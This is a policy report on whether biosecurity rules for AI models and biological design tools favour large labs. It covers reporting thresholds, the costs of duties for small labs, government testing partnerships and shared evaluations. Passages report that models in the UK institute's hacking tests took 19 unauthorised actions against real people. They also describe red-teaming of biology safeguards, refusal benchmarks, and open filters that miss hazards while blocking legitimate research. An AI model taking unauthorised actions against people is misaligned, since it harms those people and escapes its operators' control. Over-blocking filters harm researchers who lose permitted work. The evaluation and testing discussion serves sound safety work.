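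EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, while the order was in force, so the rule did apply to a startup. It may not have applied to universities. The duty to report on models covered "companies", while the next clause, on large computing clusters, also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities". On a literal reading, a university or a nonprofit such as Arc could have trained a biological model of any size without reporting it.

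The order set a higher reporting threshold for general models than for biological ones. Meta's language model Galactica-120B was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, partly on protein and gene databases, but it probably escaped the lower threshold because most of its training data was text. Epoch calculated that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could train on every known protein sequence, about 7 billion, and still not count as primarily biological. A large lab could therefore have avoided reporting while a specialist startup using a hundredth of the compute had to file. This would have raised the startup's costs, but only by the cost of the reports. In 2024 the Commerce Department forecast that its own survey of AI developers would take each company 333 to 1,000 hours a year, which is 1.6% to 4.8% of the working time of a ten-person firm.

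If the order had survived, it would have covered more developers every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold compute would reach the threshold in under two years. Nothing has replaced the biological threshold since the order was revoked in January 2025.

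### What current laws reach

California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, far above the training compute of any known biological design tool. The EU threshold is lower, at 10^25, but a DNA model probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a criterion. The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research may also cover many university models. Senator Warner's bill uses capability as its test, so it might cover a biological tool, depending on how officials interpret it.

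The American DNA screening policy affects federally funded users of these tools only when they order the DNA for their designs.

A small biotech firm that builds a protein model therefore has almost no duties under these laws today. The moat argument about these tools is about proposed rules.

### What four duties would ask of ten people

Under proposals for biological tools, a ten-person university laboratory that releases one new model a year would be asked to do some mix of evaluating the model before release, managing access to it, leaving pathogen data out of training, and controlling sensitive datasets.

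Evo 2 has the best-documented evaluation. Brixi and colleagues consulted outside biosecurity experts and found that the model could not predict how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans. When they prompted it to generate viral proteins, the results were effectively random. They describe this as one of the most comprehensive risk assessments of a biological model so far. Arc had Stanford and Nvidia as partners, though, and a laboratory of ten people may have nobody who knows virology. A reasonable guess is that such an evaluation would take two people two months. Epoch's figures imply that only about a dozen of the biology-specific models had any documented risk assessment, so this would be new work for nearly every developer.

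Removing pathogen data is less of a burden, and a laboratory that does it can still release its model openly. Arc left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and published everything, including the weights and the training data. Viruses make up about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, so most laboratories would lose little. But a group designing vaccines would no longer have a reason to build its model.

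Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task could get round the exclusion, so the protection may not last. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* adds that a model might learn something about dangerous viruses from harmless relatives, because they share ancestors, though nobody knows how much. A law that required exclusion could impose a modest burden for a benefit that nobody has measured well.

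Managed access means giving a tool only to people the developer has checked. In January 2026, NTI published a managed access framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello. It proposes tiers based on how risky a tool is and practices for verifying that users are legitimate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tiers ranging from fully open weights, to access for vetted researchers, to a service where users never receive the model. Some developers already restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein design tool AlphaProteo only to selected researchers.

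Managed access takes more staff time when a tool has more users. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models from Hugging Face alone. One person can download a model several times, so suppose those downloads came from 10,000 users. If each check took 15.6 minutes, as customer checks did in the study of DNA suppliers, vetting them all would take 2,600 hours, or 15 months of one person's work. A tool with 200 users would need 52 hours. The laboratory would also have to run a service or manage licences for as long as people used the tool, often after the grant had ended and the student who built it had left.

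The table adds these up in months of one person's work. Only the 15.6-minute figure comes from a measurement, and the other entries are guesses.

| Duty | Tool with 200 users | Tool with 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | 4 months | 4 months |
| Excluding pathogen data and checking the result | 1 month | 1 month |
| Vetting users | 0.3 months | 15 months |
| Running the restricted service | 3 months | 3 months |
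| **Total** | **8.3 months (7% of the laboratory's year)** | **23 months (19%)** |

An engineer's work for 8.3 months would cost $166,000 at the $20,000 a month assumed earlier. University pay is lower, but a training run of 10^22 FLOP costs between $11,000 and $100,000, so the duties could cost more than the computing. A university also has no sales to spread the cost over.

### The 2026 proposals on data

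The newest proposals would regulate the data and leave most models alone. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) follows an appeal that more than 100 researchers endorsed after the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts pathogen data into five tiers by how much they would add to a model's dangerous abilities. It proposes technical restrictions for each tier and rules for new data of this kind.

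Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the *Science* article, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that the aim is to restrict only the most dangerous functional data and keep the rest open. Functional data record what a sequence does, such as how a mutation changes a virus, and are much scarcer than sequence data.

A laboratory that never used the restricted data tiers would have no extra work. A laboratory that did would have to apply for access, keep the data on secure computers and stop publishing them alongside its papers. That might take a couple of months, plus the wait for access. Universities already do something similar for patients' genetic records. The rules would be hardest to apply during an epidemic, when researchers need to share data about a new virus quickly but the case for restricting those data is strongest.

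### Would the work move into large companies?

A university or a small firm might give up a tool rather than take on these duties, while a drug company or an AI lab could add them to the work of an existing compliance team. Small biotech firms would also lose free inputs. In Epoch's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adapted from an existing one, 58 of them from Meta's ESM-2, a family of open protein models. If the makers of such base models had to vet every user, the requirement would affect everyone who builds on them.

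Some of this shift may happen even without regulation. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that large AI companies' interest in biology will move innovation from universities towards industry, and attributes this to commercial opportunity. A future decline in academic tools would therefore be weak evidence of harm from regulation unless it began when a rule was introduced and was worst among the tools the rule covered.

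Defenders of narrow rules can argue that the rules would affect few developers. If all 1,131 tools in the RAND Europe index needed a four-month evaluation, the work would take about 377 person-years, compared with just over four for the 13 tools in the highest category. The true number of risky tools is probably higher than 13, since 1,074 of the tools were never scored, but it would have to be many times higher before the burden spread across the field. Of the 1,009 models whose datasets Epoch could identify, 38 used GISAID, the main database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and the proposed data restrictions would cover only the most dangerous functional data.

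I find the defenders more convincing on cost, if the rule names the risky data or capabilities and doesn't rely on compute. The critics have a better point about access. If data are the scarce input, whoever is allowed to use the restricted data gains an advantage that small rivals can't buy. A large company with secure computers and a biosafety office would qualify more easily than a startup, and its advantage could last for years. The effect on competition therefore depends heavily on whether a ten-person firm can get approval in weeks.

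Lawmakers could also put some of the duty on whoever connects a tool to a general-purpose AI agent. Zakaria argues that such connections could lower the barriers to misuse, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for safeguards on the whole system as well as the underlying model. The operator would often be a large AI company, which already filters requests. But like a duty on hosts of open models, this would miss people who run everything on their own computers, so it could only supplement controls on the most dangerous data.

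Most help with compliance has so far come as tools, with little sign of money. The 2023 order told federal agencies to help make testing environments available, but it lasted only 15 months. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk and list voluntary safeguards, based on the features and release plans its developer enters. It could save a laboratory some of the four months assumed for evaluation, though RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate. Funders could do more by including the cost of the evaluation and the user checks in the grant that pays for the model. At the costs assumed here, that would add about 7% to the budget of a laboratory with a little-used tool.

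## Government testing partnerships as an advantage for large labs

Five companies, all very large or very well funded, have announced agreements that let the US government test their models before release: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If they get expert tests and contact with officials that startups can't buy, they may have a moat that doesn't depend on any law. Partners seem to get better tests, and some large companies have helped write the rules, but the partnerships haven't clearly won them government business or protected them from government orders.

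### Why some tests need a government

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A lab therefore has no lawful reference for checking whether its model answers design questions correctly. Its staff can't tell a dangerous answer from a harmless mistake, and a tester who got a correct answer might be holding classified information. The US Department of Energy's laboratories have cleared staff and computers approved for such material.

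The need for government help with testing is weaker for biology, because scientific journals contain most of the relevant knowledge. Private groups have already done much of the hardest testing, including the eight-week laboratory trial and SecureBio's written tests. Governments still know things that private testers don't, such as what past weapons programmes struggled with and what today's attackers are attempting. An agreement with a government can also settle in advance how testers should handle a hazardous answer, which a company acting alone has to guess.

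OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal rules lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government assets that no company can replicate. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that these are real assets, but says that using them to evaluate AI models would take clearances, data-sharing arrangements and cooperation between agencies that don't yet exist in usable form. If so, labs that partner with the government may be getting less from these assets than outsiders imagine.

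### A filter built from a list of warning signs

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, worked around part of this problem. NNSA staff had been red-teaming Anthropic's models since 2024, but the agency couldn't share classified material and Anthropic couldn't share its customers' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that allowed Anthropic's engineers to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred invented conversations.

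In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had separated worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power or medicine, with 96% accuracy in early tests. Those tests used invented conversations, which may be easier to sort than real ones. Still, no company could have written the list of warning signs by itself. Anthropic published the general method and the accuracy figure but kept the warning signs private, and said it would share its approach with the large labs' Frontier Model Forum. Any benefit would therefore reach other large labs before a startup like Heron.

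### Who takes part, and what the public sees

The American agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the office had a different name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three on 5 May 2026 and said CAISI had renegotiated the first two. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback.

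In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a government testing agreement, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, and officials were emailing the company to ask for one. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, but apparently hadn't announced an agreement by December.

CAISI itself has had a bad year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes an office with 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. (The administration has also renamed it CAISSI, with the added letters standing for "Super Intelligence".)

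The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which tests models that developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share voluntarily. In 2024 it and its US counterpart published joint reports on two new models, which included results from biology tests. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. The administration had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

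Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, unlike under Senator Warner's bill. Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August and briefed a few companies on it, but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability. The order therefore does little directly about biological misuse, but it shows how officials choose whom to work with.

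The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, made promises about internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December they agreed with officials that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls described in the article concern models that get into computer systems unexpectedly, and the article doesn't mention biology.

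| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests before and after release, some in classified settings, with comments from several agencies | Names, general terms and some earlier results; no recent reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Tests before release and attempts to break safeguards | Some results, and its testing software |
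| Nuclear filter | Anthropic and the NNSA | A classifier based on government expertise | The general method and an accuracy figure |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer a covered closed model; OpenAI says it has | A review of up to 30 days | No framework, and no duty to publish results or participants |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No tests; meetings with officials about carrying it out | The accord and its deadlines |

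### Better tests

The best evidence of an advantage concerns biology. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the British institute had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse, using access that outsiders don't get. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them. Anthropic gave a similar account of its own filters the same month, and said one discovery had led it to redesign part of the system. Both companies chose what to disclose, but neither had much reason to invent flaws in its own product.

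CAISI completed 40 evaluations in about 20 months, or 24 a year. If they used its whole annual budget of 10 million dollars, each cost a little over 400,000 dollars. This is only a rough guide, since other agencies lend staff and CAISI does other work. Saving that much would make little difference to a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars, but it would nearly cover Heron's low package of tests and filters, estimated earlier at 455,000 dollars a year. The companies that don't get free government testing would therefore save the most from it relative to their revenue.

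### Advance notice of the rules

The August framework gave a few companies information that others lacked. The order keeps the coverage threshold secret and lets officials share it with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing would be covered. Five weeks after the briefing, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign that the framework had been published.

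It is less clear how much earlier the large labs knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. But Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework, plans closed-door talks* reports that Sam Altman had recently been to the White House to discuss them. Both could be true if Altman discussed a draft. The press also reported the main terms within hours, so the lasting advantage is probably knowledge of the threshold and the benchmarks, which could be very useful for a hacking test. The biological rules now in force have no comparable secret, because their thresholds are in published laws.

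### Selling to the government

Passing a government test might help a company win government customers, but the Pentagon's largest early awards to AI developers don't fit this well. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, ten months before Google and xAI signed with CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* mentions both the agreements and newer Pentagon deals, but gives no evidence that one led to the other. Large companies likely get both testing agreements and contracts because they have the best models.

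There are signs that companies are using the tests for publicity. In the week OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, Altman said the company had submitted the model for government review and called the process "productive". The law firm Taft advises in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part may become an industry norm. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), some open-weight developers said that leaving open models out could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. Others thought the exclusion would help companies that are catching up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

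So far the first worry seems premature. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part or how a model performed, so a buyer can't ask for a passing result. That could change quickly if a federal purchasing rule required a review.

### Influence over standards

Large companies helped write the Accord, and no startup signed it. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), the Accord began when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the big AI companies could agree on, and sent other executives a draft before they met Trump.

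The agreement is weak and voluntary, though, and places no burden on startups. Ramzanali and Lenhart note reports that Zuckerberg told Trump a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. This looks more like regulatory capture aimed at keeping rules light than at keeping rivals out. The agreement could still hurt newcomers if Congress later made the signatories' audit arrangements a legal standard, because the six signatories would have designed them around their own organisations.

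Influence over biological rules would matter most in the choice of testing methods. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the government could acquire the models, methods and staff it lacks and do the work alone, so it would be choosing to work with the companies for speed. It also warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best.

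However, NIST published its draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in 2024 and 2025 and invited comments from anyone. A startup could comment on the same drafts as OpenAI, although it would have fewer people to do so. To show that testing partners had shaped the guidance, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts with what each company asked for, and that record wouldn't include private meetings.

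### What partners put up with

Under the August framework, developers would have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their employees' access during the review. These requirements would burden a lab that uses its newest model for research. As with other review delays, the burden would be heavier for Heron, which has no older product to sell.

The two companies whose models the government restricted in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, were CAISI's two oldest partners. No public evidence shows that the testing caused the restrictions, but the goodwill it earned didn't prevent them.

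Testers also publish embarrassing results, which a developer can avoid by sharing nothing with them. Nolan reports that the British institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

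The government can publicly evaluate a developer's models without a testing agreement, at least if the models are open. In September 2025 CAISI published an unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek, which had no agreement with it. CAISI didn't need permission because anyone can download those models. A developer with an agreement can hear about a weakness privately and fix it before launch, whereas one without an agreement may first read about it in a public report.

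### Privilege or a small budget

A short list of partners could mean favouritism, or it could mean that an office with 10 million dollars a year tests only the most capable models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers would release about 17 models above 10^26 FLOP during 2026 and about 32 above 10^25. At 24 evaluations a year, CAISI could test each model above 10^26 FLOP once, but not all those above 10^25. Proposals to open government testing to every developer would need a much larger budget.

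Officials also pursued an agreement with Meta, which would be odd if they were trying to limit the benefits to a few labs. I lean towards the budget as the main explanation, but there is too little public evidence to be sure. NIST didn't specify in its announcement what a developer must do to qualify, and the threshold under the executive order is secret.

CAISI could help show whether its testing partnerships favor large labs by publishing its written entry criteria, the number of refusals with reasons, and waiting times by company size. It could do this without revealing any test questions. Suppose a startup's model matched a partner's on a public biology test, but CAISI accepted the partner's model for testing after three weeks and the startup's after five months. It would be hard to explain that gap by risk. If every refusal involved a model far behind the frontier, the claim that large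 labs get privileged access would be much weaker.

In coverage of the August framework, no small developer says that officials turned it away, but smaller labs do describe uncertainty. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Semafor expected companies outside the briefing to face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, and Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would be left out.

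The lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that access is open. An informal process may not produce a rejection letter, and a startup that hopes for government contracts has a reason to keep quiet about a refusal. A developer that doesn't know the threshold for access may never apply, so there could be no refusals even if small companies lack access.

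## Public evaluations and shared safeguards as a way to lower the cost

More than half of what Heron would spend on the high package of tests and safeguards would go to things every developer could share. A private question set ($400,000), a laboratory trial ($1.9 million) and the engineering for a filter ($480,000) make up about $2.8 million of the $5.3 million. The rest would go to work that depends on Heron's own model and customers, such as hiring experts to attack the model, running the filter and checking who the biologists are. The low package, at $455,000, has much less to share because it already assumes public tests and somebody else's filter.

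### What a startup can already get for free

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. Anyone can use it to give a model a multi-step task, score the answers and keep a log, and it comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. At the $20,000 a month assumed for Heron's engineers, six months of that work would cost $120,000.

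A team also needs an isolated environment for running untrusted code, a way to track its calls to models, and enough computing power to host a large model. Most teams build this set-up from scratch, so the institute has published a guide to its own. Heron would still have to find the engineers and the most sensitive biology questions, which aren't in the ready-made tests because those are all public.

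Several biology tests are public too, but they show little once a model beats the experts. SecureBio's *BioTIER* instead measures whether a model refuses what it should. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse if they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. SecureBio offers the set to developers so they can test models before release. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous requests refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. When SecureBio retested four leading models some weeks later, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, so a startup would have to repeat the test regularly. Refusing a direct question also doesn't show that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

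Free filters are the weakest item on the list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model that decides whether a message breaks a policy the developer has written. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard needs a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, this kind of checking took up to 16% of all computing. The same share of Heron's $20 million computing budget would be $3.2 million a year, over three times what the high package allows.

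*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a post by the biology software company LatchBio, tests six open filters on 40 legitimate research tasks and 33 that conceal a hazard. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but also blocked 55% of the legitimate tasks. OpenAI's filter caught 24% of the hazards and blocked 28% of the legitimate tasks. The filters often seemed to react to the name of a disease, and five of the six blocked a project to control malaria. LatchBio helped write the tasks and made them hard on purpose, and most of the filters were built for general moderation. Still, a startup that relied on one of them could lose many of its biology customers and get little protection. LatchBio didn't test HaloGuard, the filter assumed in the low package.

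More specialised filters exist, but they are harder to get. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces BioSafe-Guard, which flags requests to design toxins. According to *Request access to BioSafe-Guard*, its makers review every request by hand, grant access only to individual verified researchers, and forbid them to share it. The page doesn't mention companies that want to put the filter in a product.

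The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available safeguards against biological misuse, and other Forum briefs classify the tests and suggest what to report. Heron could use them to plan its testing and avoid paying a consultant for the same advice. Heron would still need the test questions, the detailed procedures and people who can interpret the results.

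### Why the best tests stay private

Questions about the most dangerous steps are too hazardous to publish. Any question posted online can also end up in training data, so a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish the general method, main findings and limitations of a study. They would share detailed methods and full threat scenarios only with trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers. They would share private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses only with those who need them to make a decision. Test makers already work in a similar way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks but publishes only two of them.

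SecureBio found one topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question they should have refused, and it doesn't name the topic publicly. Naming it would tell attackers where to look, but a startup that doesn't know the topic can't fix the gap. Although these precautions make sense for security, they favour companies the test makers already trust.

A startup such as Heron could instead let the test's owner examine its model. The owner would run the questions on its own secure computers and send back a score and a list of weak areas, without showing the startup the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that secure arrangements for outside testing can allow close scrutiny with little loss of security, but notes that the arrangements now in place fall short of what is possible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models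 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) leaves for future work the tools that would make this access cheaper and safer.

### Designs for public provision

The Institute for Security and Technology calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's June plan a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier, because the plan doesn't settle who pays for them. Governments and companies could cover the cost in several ways.

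A government testing service would test any developer's model free of charge. The Institute thinks that with only about five frontier labs to cover, government testers could be quicker to set up and harder to capture than a new private testing industry. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded test suites that the law protects from developers' influence. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that outside researchers often can't afford large-scale testing unless a government or a developer provides the facilities.

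Vouchers would let a startup choose its evaluator. Heron might get a $250,000 voucher to spend with any qualified evaluator. But while qualified evaluators are scarce, vouchers will mostly raise evaluators' prices.

Under pooled industry funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Anthropic suggested this in June 2026, mainly to keep evaluators from depending on the companies they judge. It also suggested that an agency could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers. Anthropic's proposal covers only very large developers, so a startup would neither pay into the fund nor benefit from it unless lawmakers extended it to smaller companies.

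**A shared hosted filter** would check each request for Heron before its model answered, much as free screening services check DNA orders for small suppliers. It could use lists of warning signs too sensitive to hand out, like the list behind Anthropic's nuclear filter. But Heron would have to send its customers' messages to an outside body. The filter would also see only text, so it couldn't use the cheap method of reading the model's internal calculations. It wouldn't check requests to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

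**Sandboxes and reduced fees** are the European Union's approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a regulatory sandbox as a limited setting where companies try out products with a regulator's guidance and less risk of liability. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, give small firms priority and generally let them in for free. A company that follows the guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage it causes. The Act also lowers the fees that small firms pay for official assessments of high-risk uses, such as some medical devices. Neither measure would help much with biological duties, because general-purpose models don't go through those assessments, and the Commission enforces the duties on those models while national authorities run most of the sandboxes.

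**Public computing** is part of California's SB 53, which provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work. Cheap computing would help developers more with training than with testing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that evaluations take relatively little computing and that experts are the scarce resource. Open-weight developers are an exception, since retraining a model to find the worst it can do could cost about a million dollars in computing.

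### Sharing a suite that costs $2 million a year

Suppose, for illustration, that a suite of biological tests costs $2 million a year to maintain, because experts have to keep replacing questions that have become too easy for models. Suppose also that running it on one developer's model and explaining the results costs $30,000 a year.

| Developers | Cost to each, buying its own | Cost to each, sharing equally | Total, buying separately | Total, sharing |
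|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.03 million | $530,000 | $8.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 20 | $2.03 million | $130,000 | $40.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 100 | $2.03 million | $50,000 | $203 million | $5 million |

For Heron, with revenue of $50 million, the cost would fall from 4.1% of revenue to 1.1% if four developers took part, 0.26% with 20 and 0.1% with 100. Most of the saving comes from the first few members, so a scheme doesn't need 100. Recruiting that many would also be difficult, since Epoch counted only 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

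How developers split the cost can matter more than how many there are. Suppose the 20 developers are four labs with revenue of $50 billion each and 16 startups like Heron. If they divide the $2 million in proportion to revenue, each lab pays about $498,000 and each startup about $500, plus the $30,000 for its own run.

Calculating savings from the total cost of buying separately overstates them, because few startups would buy a $2 million suite. The rest would run only the public tests, which might not be enough. For them, sharing would mainly provide better tests for a little more money.

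### Objections

Public bodies may lack the staff to run these evaluations, even with enough money. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, up from $10 million now. At the $400,000 per evaluation estimated earlier, that would pay for 250 evaluations a year, while forecasters expected only about 32 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. But CAISI would also need to hire virologists, and the Institute expects it to struggle to match industry salaries.

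A free service would probably also have a queue. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, but models would then go untested when the testers were busiest. The Institute suggests a limited extension instead. An agency could also reserve places for small developers.

Developers may learn to pass a uniform test. If they all train their models to refuse the same few hundred prompts, scores will rise faster than safety, and the models may share the same gaps. Hidden questions that change each year would help, and they account for a large part of the $2 million. But there is also a good argument for a uniform test. SecureBio found that a single permissive model answered 95% of the requests that models should refuse, and that adding five more raised this only to 97.5%. Since an attacker needs just one weak model, raising the weakest developers to a common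 standard may do more for safety than further work at the strongest labs.

A shared filter could also fail for every developer using it at once. If it missed a dangerous request, a victim might sue Heron, and Heron would blame a filter it wasn't allowed to inspect. The filter's operator would probably ask for legal immunity before taking the job. Anthropic's proposals give developers no such protection, so Heron could be left responsible for the operator's mistake. A contract could divide the liability if the operator had enough insurance to pay its share.

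A free suite would also save a large lab $2 million, but that is 4% of Heron's revenue and only 0.004% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, so the subsidy still improves the startup's position. I worry more that the large labs would supply the methods, as in OpenAI's plan for CAISI, and that the suite would create extra work for anyone who builds a different kind of model.

### What a trial would need to measure

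Cheaper testing doesn't necessarily lower barriers to entry. If startups spend less on tests but the number releasing models doesn't rise, testing costs probably weren't what kept them out. A trial of shared tests should record how many developers train and release a model, how long they take, how much they raise from investors and how much they spend on tests. It should also examine some of the same models more deeply to see whether the shared tests miss dangers.

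The fairest method is a lottery. If more developers apply than the scheme can serve, officials could draw names and compare winners with losers. Suppose 30% of developers would release a model within a year without help and 60% with it. With the formula and settings used for the laboratory trial, the lottery would need about 45 developers in each group to detect that difference. There aren't 90 small developers near the frontier, so a trial there could measure costs and delays but not entry.

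Biological design tools would give a trial of free evaluations a larger sample, since Epoch found 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. A funder could offer the evaluations to half of the laboratories that applied, then compare how many in each half released their tools and with what safeguards. The result might not carry over to large language models, where training costs so much more than testing. Officials would also have to ask each participant what testing it would have done without the scheme, because paying for tests that a large lab would have funded anyway doesn't make entry easier for anyone.
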